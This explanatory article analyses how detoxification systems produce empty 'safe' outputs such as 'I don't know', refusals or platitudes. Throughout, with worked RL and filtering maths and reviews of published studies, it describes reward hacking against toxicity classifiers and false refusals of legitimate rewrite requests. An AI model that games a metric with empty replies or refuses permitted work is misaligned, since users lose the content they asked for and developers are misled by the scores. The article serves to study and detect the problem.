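# Degenerate safe answers in text detoxification: how empty replies pass toxicity classifiers and how to detect them

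## What is a degenerate safe answer?

A degenerate safe answer is an output that scores as non-toxic because it says little or nothing. "I don't know" is the classic example, but a refusal, a platitude or a blank line also counts. Text detoxification is the task of removing abuse from a text, ideally while keeping its meaning. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a kind of style transfer, in which a program changes the manner of a text but not its content, and lists online moderation and customer-support chatbots among its uses. A degenerate safe answer has an inoffensive tone but loses what the original text said.

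### Three settings

In the most literal setting, a program called a rewriter takes a person's comment and returns a cleaner one. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in multilingual detoxification where the input was a single sentence with some toxic language and the output had to be a faithful paraphrase in a neutral tone. The organisers limited the task to explicit toxicity in texts that still had meaningful neutral content. Human annotators follow much the same rule. For *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which deals with Tatar, they had to change as little as possible and record whether they had only deleted a toxic word or had reworded the sentence.

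Rewriters are also used in live chat. The gaming platform Roblox began rephrasing profanity in game chat in March 2026, so "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!". Its older filter replaced a blocked message with a row of hash marks. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) gives the example of a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster behind them. The friend sees only "###########", which is civil but leaves out the warning.

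Detoxification can also act on a chatbot's draft reply. A classifier checks the draft before the user sees it, and if the draft fails, the system sends other text instead. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) uses a canned apology or a change of subject. A rewriter could instead remove the toxicity from the draft and keep its point.

In the remaining setting, a language model continues a passage from its opening, and the method steers the continuation away from abuse rather than repairing finished text. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, do this by slightly changing the vectors of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The model writes 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), a classifier scores them, and the process repeats until the toxicity score drops below 0.5. Shao, Wang and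 colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, intervene earlier by rewriting toxic training text and training models on the result. They then test what those models write.

What an empty output loses depends on the task. A rewriter has a source text, so one can check which of its claims the output keeps. A chatbot has a message, so one can check whether the reply answers it. A continuation has only a prompt, which thousands of continuations would suit, so it makes little sense to ask whether the output kept the meaning. One can at most check whether it develops the prompt.

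### What a toxicity classifier takes in and returns

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). For most of a decade, the standard one was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave the conversation. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the tool, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

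The input is a sentence or short text on its own, without the sender, the target or the conversation around it. Hartmann and colleagues add that the service scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. Saglam and Kalogerias write the whole arrangement as a function,

h: Y → [0, 1],

where Y is the set of all possible output strings. The only thing that goes into h is the output. The user's comment, the message that the chatbot was answering and the prompt are nowhere in it. Some classifiers do take in more. Xu and colleagues trained one on multi-turn conversations, with the earlier turns as input, but its job was still to decide whether a message was offensive in context, and a reply can be inoffensive in context without answering anything.

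Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. Saglam and Kalogerias treat it as a probability, with 0.5 as the point where a text becomes more likely toxic than not, and cite 88% agreement with human raters at that threshold. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mix that no real forum resembles. Both can be mostly right, because a score can be a fair probability for that artificial mix but misleading for text from anywhere else.

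### One comment and eight outputs

An invented comment on a software release reads, "This update is garbage, whoever shipped it is an idiot, it deletes saved files." It is rude about a product, insults a person, and reports a serious bug. The table shows eight outputs that a rewriter might return. The outputs and verdicts are illustrative.

| Kind of output | Text | Fluent? | Coherent? | Informative? | Keeps the meaning? |
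|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | "This update is very bad and releasing it was a serious mistake: it deletes saved files." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near-copy | "This update is trash, whoever shipped it is an idiot, it deletes saved files." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, abuse included |
| Stock reply | "I don't know." | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with offensive content." | Yes | As a reply, perhaps; as a rewrite, no | No | No |
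| Platitude | "Updates can be frustrating, and everyone has an opinion." | Yes | Yes | No | Only the topic |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The museum opens at nine on Sundays." | Yes | No | Yes, about something else | No |
| Word salad | "Saved whoever it update files this shipped deletes." | No | No | No | No |
| Empty string | (nothing) | Nothing to judge | No | No | No |

Fluency is whether a text is grammatical and natural, regardless of what it says. The museum sentence is as fluent as the faithful rewrite. Coherence is whether a text makes sense and fits the message or context it answers, and the museum sentence fails this test. Informativeness is whether a text says something specific that an empty or stock reply would not. The museum sentence passes this test because it gives opening hours. Meaning preservation therefore has to be judged separately, by checking whether the output still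 makes the source's claims without the abuse.

The most important claim in this comment is that the update deletes saved files, but the judgment of the update also matters. It is arguable whether "whoever shipped it is an idiot" contains anything worth keeping. The faithful rewrite keeps the blame and drops the insult. Deleting words would not have been enough here, because the sentence is incomplete without "garbage".

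The near-copy swaps one rude word for another, so it keeps all of the original's meaning, including the insult. This is the opposite failure from a degenerate safe answer, and the near-copy is the only output in the table that contains any abuse for a classifier to detect.

"I don't know" omits the bug, the verdict and even the topic. It is worse than silence because it appears under the name of a user who knew exactly what was wrong. The refusal has the same defect and also makes the user seem to be apologising. The platitude is harder to catch because it stays on the subject of updates and has a mildly negative tone, so a hurried reader might accept it. But a developer who reads it will not look for a bug that destroys files. The word salad uses only words from the comment, but their new order no longer conveys the report. The empty string removes even the fact that somebody complained,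 which Roblox's hash marks preserve.

Degenerate safe answers include stock replies (fixed or nearly fixed phrases that fit almost any input), refusals, platitudes and empty strings. Word salad also counts because it has no meaning. The museum sentence is a borderline case. It has meaning, so "irrelevant" describes it better than "empty", but a classifier that receives only the output cannot distinguish the two.

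Human raters can miss empty replies just as easily if they are asked to judge only toxicity and fluency. *CausalDetox* (2026), a study in the continuation setting, had its raters score 60 outputs each only on these two qualities, and "I don't know" would do well on both.

Researchers who work on rewriting usually compute three automatic scores, which Protasov and colleagues set out. Style accuracy (STA) is the share of outputs that a classifier judges non-toxic or, for a single output, the probability it assigns to "non-toxic". Content similarity (SIM) is how close the output's meaning is to the source's. To get it, a model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Fluency (FL) has its own score, and the joint score J multiplies all three for each output and averages over the n outputs:

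J = (1/n) Σ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · FL(yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a source text and yᵢ is the output for it. In the version that Protasov and colleagues take as their baseline, the fluency term is really a measure of how many character sequences the output shares with a human-written rewrite, which is a rather different thing from being grammatical.

### The same words from different causes

A user can receive the reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" in at least three ways, and the remedy depends on which one produced it.

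A degenerate safe answer may be a shortcut that the system learned. If developers train a rewriter to lower a toxicity score, and empty outputs reliably lower it, training can push the rewriter towards them. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task, and it results from a flaw in the training signal.

A degenerate safe answer may instead come from a general-purpose language model's safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Such a model can refuse to rewrite a comment because it contains an insult, even though the request was to remove the insult. Declining a legitimate request like this is called a false refusal. It can happen without any detoxification training, so fixing a detoxification reward would not prevent it.

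A stock reply may also be deliberate, like the canned apology that Xu and colleagues wrote for their system. A non-answer can even be the correct output. *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a program can pick the best of four replies to a conversation. A harder version sometimes replaces the correct reply with a line like "Could you repeat that?", which becomes the right choice because the other three are wrong. In detoxification, the counterpart is non-detoxifiable text, such as "idiot idiot idiot", which has no meaning left to preserve once the abuse is removed. Even for these inputs, a stock phrase may not be acceptable. *DetoxLLM* (2024) gave its raters separate labels for them, and a generic statement received the bad label.

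You can't tell which of these has happened from the wording alone. You have to know how the system was built, or watch whether empty outputs become more common during training. Empty outputs also don't always come with telltale wording. Shao and colleagues searched their rewritten training text for phrases such as "i cannot" and "as an ai", checked it by hand, and found no refusals. Yet a model they trained on that text wrote shorter continuations than before, and sometimes wrote nothing.

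### "I don't know" in earlier chatbots

Dialogue researchers met this problem years before it was linked to toxicity scores. Around 2015, they began training neural networks on large collections of conversations to maximize the probability of the human reply given the message before it. The resulting chatbots were dull, and *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) describes a 2016 finding that the replies these models rated most probable, measured by average log-likelihood, tended to be trivial, such as "I don't know!" or "I'm OK". The explanation was that such replies suit many contexts.

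For example, suppose that 5% of people would answer a certain message with "I don't know", and the other 95% would be split evenly among 1,000 more specific replies, so that each of those has a probability of 0.095%. A chatbot that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always gives the most probable reply will say "I don't know" every time, even though only 5% of people would.

The 2016 proposal favoured replies with high mutual information with the message. In its simplest form, this means dividing a reply's probability given this message by its probability across all messages. If "I don't know" has a probability of 5% here and 5% everywhere, it scores 1. A specific reply with a probability of 0.095% here and 0.001% overall scores 95, so it ranks higher. Researchers also began to report distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total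 length of those outputs, which falls when a system repeats itself. Shao and colleagues still report it in 2026. Later work on generic replies tried other training objectives, better models and especially other ways of choosing words from a model's probabilities.

This history may overstate how firmly the habit was built in. In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, Khayrallah (2020) tied it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should be informative, and tested whether models give "I don't know" a higher probability than the true reply they saw in training. Reasonable baseline models did so most of the time, but tuning the training settings brought the figure below 5%. At least part of the habit therefore came from poor tuning rather than from likelihood training itself.

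A chatbot can seem sensible even when its replies have almost no content. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. They judged none of GenericBot's replies specific to the conversation, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's.

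None of this work involved toxicity. Xu and colleagues connected the problem to toxicity, also in 2020, when they remarked that a bot that answers every turn with "I don't know how to respond" is "inoffensive, but far from engaging". So they measured safety and engagingness separately.

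## Why does a toxicity classifier reward an empty answer?

A toxicity classifier scores the output alone, so if developers reward a system only for a low toxicity score, the system can get the maximum reward while ignoring its input.

### One reply for every input

In reinforcement learning, a model writes outputs, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, based their detoxification reward on one minus the output's Perspective score. With h(y) as the toxicity score of output y, this is

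r(y) = 1 − h(y).

Researchers call the model a policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives output y for input x. Training tries to maximise the average reward over inputs and outputs:

J(π) = E_x [ Σ_y π(y | x) · r(y) ].

Suppose y₀ has the lowest toxicity score of any output, and therefore the highest reward, r(y₀). No policy can average more than r(y₀), and a policy that outputs y₀ for every input averages exactly that, so it is optimal. This is true even if y₀ fits none of the inputs, because the reward doesn't depend on the input x. Another policy can match this average only if all its outputs also have the lowest possible score, which a rewriter that keeps people's complaints will rarely achieve.

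Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that under plain reward maximisation, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and object to it even when the reward is perfect, because a language model should produce varied text. Variety matters less for a rewriter, which can acceptably give the same good rewrite of a comment every time. But h ranks outputs in the same order whatever the comment was, so the highest-scoring output for one comment is the highest-scoring output for all of them.

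In this argument, y₀ could be "I don't know", an empty string or gibberish. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) removed their safeguard against drift as a test, and their model began to repeat fragments of words. But a stock reply such as "I don't know" is especially easy to learn because it is rewarded on every comment where the model tries it, whereas the model has to find a new faithful rewrite for each comment.

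### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty when the model moves away from its starting point. The reward that Faal and colleagues used has the form

R(x, y) = r(y) − β · ln[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an output ten times as likely as before, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the output loses 0.23 of its reward. The average of this logarithm over everything the new model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

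Faal and colleagues applied this to a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with β starting at 0.1. They gave the model toxic prompts and sampled 20 continuations of each. Before training, 70% of the prompts produced at least one continuation with a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. After training, 4% did. The sample continuations in the paper are mostly readable.

One can work out exactly what the penalised reward favours. For a single input, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximise

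Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ].

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. It uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for enforcing the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β( ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Rearranged, this becomes

ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + c,

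where c is the same for every output. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward / β). Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

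Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, where the starting model is the prior and the reward supplies evidence about which texts are acceptable. With a toxicity reward, the optimum is roughly what the starting model would have written, given that it wrote something harmless, and many harmless texts have no meaningful content.

### Three candidate outputs

Suppose that a rewriter has only three possible outputs for the comment about the update that deletes saved files. The probabilities and rewards below are illustrative. With β = 0.1, the calculation is:

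- faithful rewrite: 0.10 × exp(0.80 / 0.1) ≈ 298
- stock reply: 0.05 × exp(0.99 / 0.1) ≈ 997
- toxic near-copy: 0.85 × exp(0.10 / 0.1) ≈ 2.3

Dividing each number by their sum, about 1,297, gives the new shares. The table repeats this for other values of β.

| Output | Starting share | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.215 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | 10% | 0.80 | 17% | 39% | 23% | 4% |
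| Stock reply | 5% | 0.99 | 10% | 48% | 77% | 96% |
| Toxic near-copy | 85% | 0.10 | 72% | 13% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

Training at β = 0.1 almost eliminates the near-copy, as intended, but most of the near-copy's share goes to the stock reply. Halving β makes this problem worse but lowers the average toxicity score from 0.055 to 0.018, so a developer who checked only toxicity would prefer the model trained at β = 0.05.

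A stronger penalty doesn't give the faithful rewrite a majority either. Its share peaks at about 39%, when β is near 0.215. A larger β leaves too many toxic near-copies, and with a smaller β the stock reply dominates.

### When stock replies are already likely

The KL penalty depends on how unusual an output is for the starting model, and a stock reply may not be unusual. A policy that always gives the same output y has a KL divergence of −ln π₀(y). This is 2.3 for the faithful rewrite, which has a starting probability of 10%, and 3.0 for the stock reply, which has a starting probability of 5%. With β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.23 and 0.30, so the stock reply's penalty is 0.07 larger. Its reward is 0.19 higher, which more than offsets the larger penalty.

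The penalty works if the starting model almost never gives stock replies. If "I don't know" started at one in 10,000 in the example, its share at β = 0.1 would stay below 1%. But the dialogue models of the 2010s often gave "I don't know" a higher probability than the reply a person had actually given. Penalizing departures from such a model protects the stock replies that developers want to remove.

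Faal and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target of 18. A policy that always gives the same reply stays within that target if the starting model assigned the reply a probability of at least e⁻¹⁸, or about one in 66 million. The target would therefore have allowed their model to collapse in this way, though this doesn't mean that it did.

Scoring faithful rewrites higher would help, but only up to a point. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two outputs have the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratio between their starting probabilities, whatever the value of β. So if the faithful rewrite also earned 0.99, it would stay twice as common as the stock reply, and once the near-copies had gone, a third of the outputs would still be "I don't know".

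The odds of one reply against another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so even a small difference can matter a lot. In the example, the gap of 0.19 multiplies the stock reply's odds against the faithful rewrite by about 7 when β = 0.1 and by about 45 when β = 0.05.

Real training may produce less varied outputs than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the model can represent the ideal probabilities exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses what happens when it can't, for rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. With a small β, the best policy the model can represent may concentrate on very few valid outputs, even though the ideal distribution is more varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward itself,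 with the penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully.

### Why a faithful rewrite often scores as slightly toxic

The reward favors "I don't know" over a faithful rewrite because of the gap between 0.80 and 0.99. If faithful rewrites always scored as low for toxicity as "I don't know", the reward would at least be neutral between them. They often score higher because they keep the complaint, the topic and any group that the comment mentioned.

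In the example, the rewrite still calls the update very bad and its release a serious mistake. Rewrites by people also keep some of the original's negativity. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) used GPT-4 to describe 1,000 toxic sentences and their human rewrites in each of nine languages, and native speakers checked the descriptions. The rewrites had medium or low toxicity instead of high, but some kept "negative or critical undertones", which is correct when the original was a criticism.

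*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* explains that the organisers of the 2025 detoxification competition accounted for this by basing half of the style score on how an output's toxicity compares with that of human rewrites. This reduces the reward for outputs that are blander than a careful person would write.

Names of groups can raise the score even when nobody is complaining. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found the word "gay" in 0.7% of their untreated model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. Earlier research had linked this bias to the training data, where such words appear disproportionately in toxic comments. Text about ordinary topics can also be wrongly scored as toxic, as when an advertisement for a music app with "Idiot" in its name scored 0.81.

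Faal and colleagues tried to correct for the bias by training their classifier to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation alongside toxicity. This may narrow the gap for a rewrite that names a group. But a rewrite that reports a bad product would still contain a complaint, while "I don't know" contains no complaint, topic or group.

### The same pull from a filter

This can also happen without training, because filtering out toxic drafts and generating new ones changes which outputs users receive. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering as another way to approximate the same kind of target distribution, by selecting samples instead of changing the model.

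The three outputs have toxicity scores of 0.20 for the faithful rewrite, 0.01 for the stock reply and 0.90 for the near-copy. If the filter regenerates until the score is below 0.5, it removes only the near-copies. The stock reply then rises from 5% of outputs to a third of what users receive, and the faithful rewrite makes up the other two thirds. If a cautious developer lowers the threshold to 0.05, every faithful rewrite fails and every user gets the stock reply, after 20 attempts on average.

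Another common filter generates a fixed number of drafts, K, and returns the one with the lowest score. In the example, it returns the stock reply if any draft is a stock reply, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ᴷ. It returns the faithful rewrite only if the drafts include one and contain no stock reply, which happens with probability 0.95ᴷ − 0.85ᴷ.

| Number of drafts (K) | Faithful rewrite | Stock reply | Toxic near-copy |
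|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 25 | 26% | 72% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.4% | under 0.001% |

The first few extra drafts help because they give the model more chances to write something decent, but after about ten, more drafts mostly raise the chance of an empty answer. The toxicity score keeps improving through the last row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the change.

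Welbl and colleagues combined both kinds of filter. They generated up to four continuations and accepted the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, they returned the one with the lowest score. The threshold was extremely strict, but the limit of four attempts kept the selection fairly mild.

If toxicity is the only criterion, more training and more drafts both favour the blandest text. Filters and trained models can avoid this if the score also measures similarity to the source.

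### How a toxicity metric ran out in 2021

The models in the study by Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind are now mainly of historical interest, but the study shows what happens when researchers push a toxicity score as low as it will go. They tried three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They removed toxic documents from its training data, filtered its outputs as described above, and used a technique called PPLM to steer its internal state away from toxicity as it generated text.

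Their main measure, the "probability of toxicity", was the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 sampled continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5. They also tested the model without any prompt.

| Setting | Untreated model | All three methods |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Toxic prompts | 0.87 | 0.08 |

Welbl and colleagues wrote that the zero suggested they had "exhausted this metric". Six other set-ups scored 0.01 without a prompt, so the metric hardly distinguished them and could not show whether another method was better. The average highest score among the 25 continuations still ranged from 0.11 to 0.21 across these seven set-ups, but it was unclear whether such differences meant anything to a reader.

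To find out, they asked people to rate 300 continuations from each set-up, with at least three raters for each continuation. The raters also found that the methods reduced toxicity, and set-ups with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human scores. But human and Perspective scores diverged for the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75. Raters often agreed that such texts from the untreated model were toxic. After strong detoxification, raters judged most of them harmless, and the average human score fell to near zero while the average Perspective score stayed around 0.85. With all three methods, only three samples were left in this range, so that result is weak, but the trend also appears in the milder set-ups.

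Group names were common among the false alarms. After the strictest filtering of the training data, the word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Lowering the score further would largely mean avoiding the word.

The raters also judged whether each continuation was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with its prompt in topic and style. No method changed these ratings by more than about four percentage points. This is good evidence that the methods didn't produce nonsense, but weaker evidence that they didn't produce empty text, because the researchers didn't ask whether a continuation said anything specific and had already used distinct-n to remove PPLM's most repetitive samples.

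Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting text. This is usually measured by loss, the average prediction error per token on real documents, so lower is better. The strictest filter kept 22% of the training documents and raised the loss from 2.37 to 2.66. A model with less than a third as many parameters, trained on unfiltered data, had a loss of 2.62. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, as expected, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones.

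Filtering raised the model's loss more for text by or about minority groups. Before filtering, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans (loss 3.46) better than text about European Americans (3.68), but filtering raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans. The model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well before filtering, but did worse on those about women afterwards. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

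This kind of harm may not show up in the loss when a filter acts on finished outputs. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token by more than −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. If a filter accepted text about women only once in 100 million times, the loss per token on a 1,000-token document about a woman would rise by at most about 0.018. The same bound would apply to a filter that rejected nearly every long, substantive answer and accepted platitudes.

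## Have trained detoxifiers been caught giving empty answers?

Some models produce shorter, vaguer or less coherent text after detoxification, but it is harder to show that training with a toxicity score as the reward caused this.

### Shorter outputs after training on cleaned text

Shao and colleagues published the most detailed counts in April 2026. They had a language model rewrite hateful comments, and made a word less likely if a smaller model trained on the toxic originals gave it a much higher probability than the main model did. They generated 18 rewrites of each comment and kept the one with the best mix of low toxicity and similarity to the source. They then fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 640 of the rewrites.

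To test the result, they gave GPT2-XL toxic statements about social groups, sampled 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, and scored them with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. The toxicity probability is again the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5. Most prompts were "in-distribution", meaning they involved kinds of hatred that the training comments also covered, such as racism. The table gives the results for these prompts.

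| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Empty outputs | 723 | 1,073 |
| Outputs of 1 to 10 tokens | 2,182 | 4,713 |
| Mean length of those outputs | 6.35 | 3.83 |
| Outputs of more than 10 tokens | 60,720 | 57,839 |
| Mean length of all 63,625 outputs | 17.85 | 16.42 |

The share of GPT2-XL's outputs that were empty rose from 1.1% before the training to 1.7% after it. The share with ten tokens or fewer, including empty ones, nearly doubled from 4.6% to 9.1%. On prompts about disability, which the training comments didn't cover, this share rose less, from 3.8% to 5.9%.

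Shao and colleagues concluded that the model hadn't suffered mode collapse, meaning it hadn't narrowed to a few kinds of output. They pointed out that it still wrote well-formed sentences of normal length. They also repeated their search for six stock phrases on the model's outputs, and every match was a false positive, such as a sentence containing "cannot hide my true feelings".

The token counts support the claim that the outputs did not collapse completely, since 91% still had more than ten tokens. But the phrase search adds little. It can't find an empty string, and most of its six phrases are typical of a chatbot refusing a request. The search was therefore a sensible check on the rewritten comments, but GPT2-XL is not a chatbot and had little reason to write "as an ai". GPT2-XL can also be vague without using any of the phrases. For example, one test prompt claims that certain women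 are gay and should admit it, and two of the three published GPT2-XL continuations add only "if necessary" and "according to this perspective".

### How much of the toxicity drop could come from short outputs?

The published counts don't show which outputs were toxic, so they allow only a rough estimate. Across the 2,545 in-distribution prompts, the average number of short outputs per prompt rose from 1.1 before training to 2.3 after, which still left about 23 longer outputs per prompt that could score above 0.5.

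Suppose that short outputs are never toxic, that they are spread evenly over the prompts, and that longer outputs are exactly as toxic as before. If every prompt is equally risky, a toxicity probability of 0.54 means that each longer output has a chance q of being toxic, where

1 − (1 − q)^23.9 = 0.54,

so q is about 3.2%. With 22.7 longer outputs per prompt instead of 23.9, the toxicity probability falls to 0.52. The actual figure was 0.18, so on these assumptions short outputs explain almost none of the improvement.

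The short outputs may not be evenly spread, though. The fall from 0.54 to 0.18 means about 900 prompts stopped producing any toxic continuation, and there were 2,881 extra short outputs, about three for each of those prompts. If the model had learned the shortcut of stopping just when it was about to write something toxic, the short outputs could explain much more of the drop, but the length counts would look the same.

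Recomputing the toxicity probability on only the longer outputs would largely settle whether short outputs are the main reason it fell. Both models would need the same number of outputs per prompt, because a prompt with fewer outputs has fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If the probability still fell to about 0.18, short outputs would not be the main cause.

The extra short outputs may also have a cause other than detoxification. Shao and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on short comments, and many of the test prompts are already complete statements. The model may have learned that comments end soon after the writer has made a point. Training another copy on the original toxic comments would test this. If its outputs became equally short, detoxification wouldn't be the cause.

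### Does milder vocabulary explain the loss of variety?

Distinct-2 fell much more than length changed. It also fell in newer models, for example from 0.41 to 0.21 in LLaMA2-7B. Shao and colleagues attribute the fall to more moderate vocabulary. This may explain part of it, since a model that stops using slurs and eccentric spellings has fewer words to choose from.

But the rewritten comments also had milder vocabulary, and their distinct-2 rose slightly, from 0.380 to 0.389. Distinct-n depends on the amount of text, so these figures aren't on the same scale as the model's, but they moved in the opposite direction.

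Shao and colleagues also report that "toxic" word stems became 40% less frequent in the model's outputs on in-distribution prompts. They built their list from the 50 most characteristic stems in the toxic comments. It contains slurs but also "think", "good", "love" and "fact", so the drop isn't clear evidence of milder language.

The best evidence comes from versions of GPT2-XL trained on the output of simpler rewriting methods.

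| Training text | Toxicity probability | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Rewrites from a prompt alone | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Rewrites with toxic words suppressed | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Full method | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Training on the simplest rewrites removed much of the variety but hardly any of the toxicity. Suppressing toxic words then almost halved the toxicity with little further loss of variety. So most of the lost variety probably comes from fine-tuning on a small set of similar texts, and the model could have become less toxic without getting that repetitive. The last step is less reassuring because toxicity and variety both fell. It also changed several sampling settings at once, so it is hard to say why.

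Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, gives another clue because common stock phrases usually have low perplexity. For the detoxified GPT2-XL, it rose from 17.5 to 21.5, which doesn't fit a model that has settled on a few stock phrases. UNIDETOX, a rival method in the same comparison, has results that fit stock phrases better. With LLaMA2-7B, it cut distinct-2 from 0.41 to 0.22 while perplexity fell slightly, from 7.5 to 7.0. That would be a good reason to read UNIDETOX's outputs, though it doesn't prove that they are stock replies.

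Distinct-n and average length are useful because they take little compute to measure before and after training, but they are only warning signs. Distinct-n is also low when a rewriter gives the same good rewrite 25 times, and a long platitude raises average length as much as a detailed answer of the same length.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger detoxification may make outputs "more conservative or template-like", and that they relied mainly on automatic measures. They also used Detoxify both to select the training texts and to score the trained models, which may make the toxicity results look better than they are. Their data show a modest shift towards short outputs and a large loss of variety, but don't establish that the model avoided toxicity by saying less.

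### "I'm not sure, but I do know"

Stock replies are much easier to see in *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), even though the study was meant to avoid them. Its method, TEMP, replaces an unsafe reply with something people commonly say in similar conversations, rather than with a fixed template. The method is based on the assumption that most replies on a topic are safe and that abusive ones are outliers.

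TEMP groups replies by conversation topic, then groups the replies on each topic by meaning. It picks replacements mainly from the largest groups, and a small model learns to turn each original reply into its replacement.

The paper prints seven "healed" replies from casual conversation. Six begin "I'm not sure", and four of those continue "but I do know". In one example, a user rudely tells someone to look up information for themselves. The original reply is that people shouldn't make claims they won't back up, which is blunt but fair. TEMP's version is that "it is a good idea to get it done", and a user who is bored with the conversation gets the same reply. The formula works better for a user who calls themselves a pathetic loser, where the reply describes them as "a good person".

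The examples suggest that TEMP does not respond specifically to different situations, although Liang and colleagues present them as evidence that it can. Seven replies are too few to establish how common the formula is, so the study's diversity scores are more informative. One of them, entropy, is higher when a system uses a wider range of wording more evenly. The table shows results on a test set in which every original reply was unsafe.

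| Method | Share of replies now safe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 0% | 8.65 |
| Classifier plus template (four versions) | 46–55% | 7.42–7.68 |
| Random replacement | 52% | 7.05 |
| TEMP, safest setting | 78% | 4.58 |
| TEMP, looser grouping | 30% | 8.10 |

At its safest setting, TEMP produced less varied replies than the templates it was supposed to improve on. This comparison is a little unfair to TEMP because the classifiers missed about half of the unsafe replies, which kept their varied wording. But random replacement made a similar share of replies safe, with much more variety than TEMP's safest setting.

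Another version of TEMP, which used safety labels to remove unsafe replies before grouping the rest, did better. On a test set of both safe and unsafe replies, its entropy was 8.68, compared with 8.08 for templates used with the same classifier, though it was slightly less safe, at 77% against 80%. The method therefore doesn't inevitably produce the repetitive formula, and Liang and colleagues don't specify which version produced the published replies.

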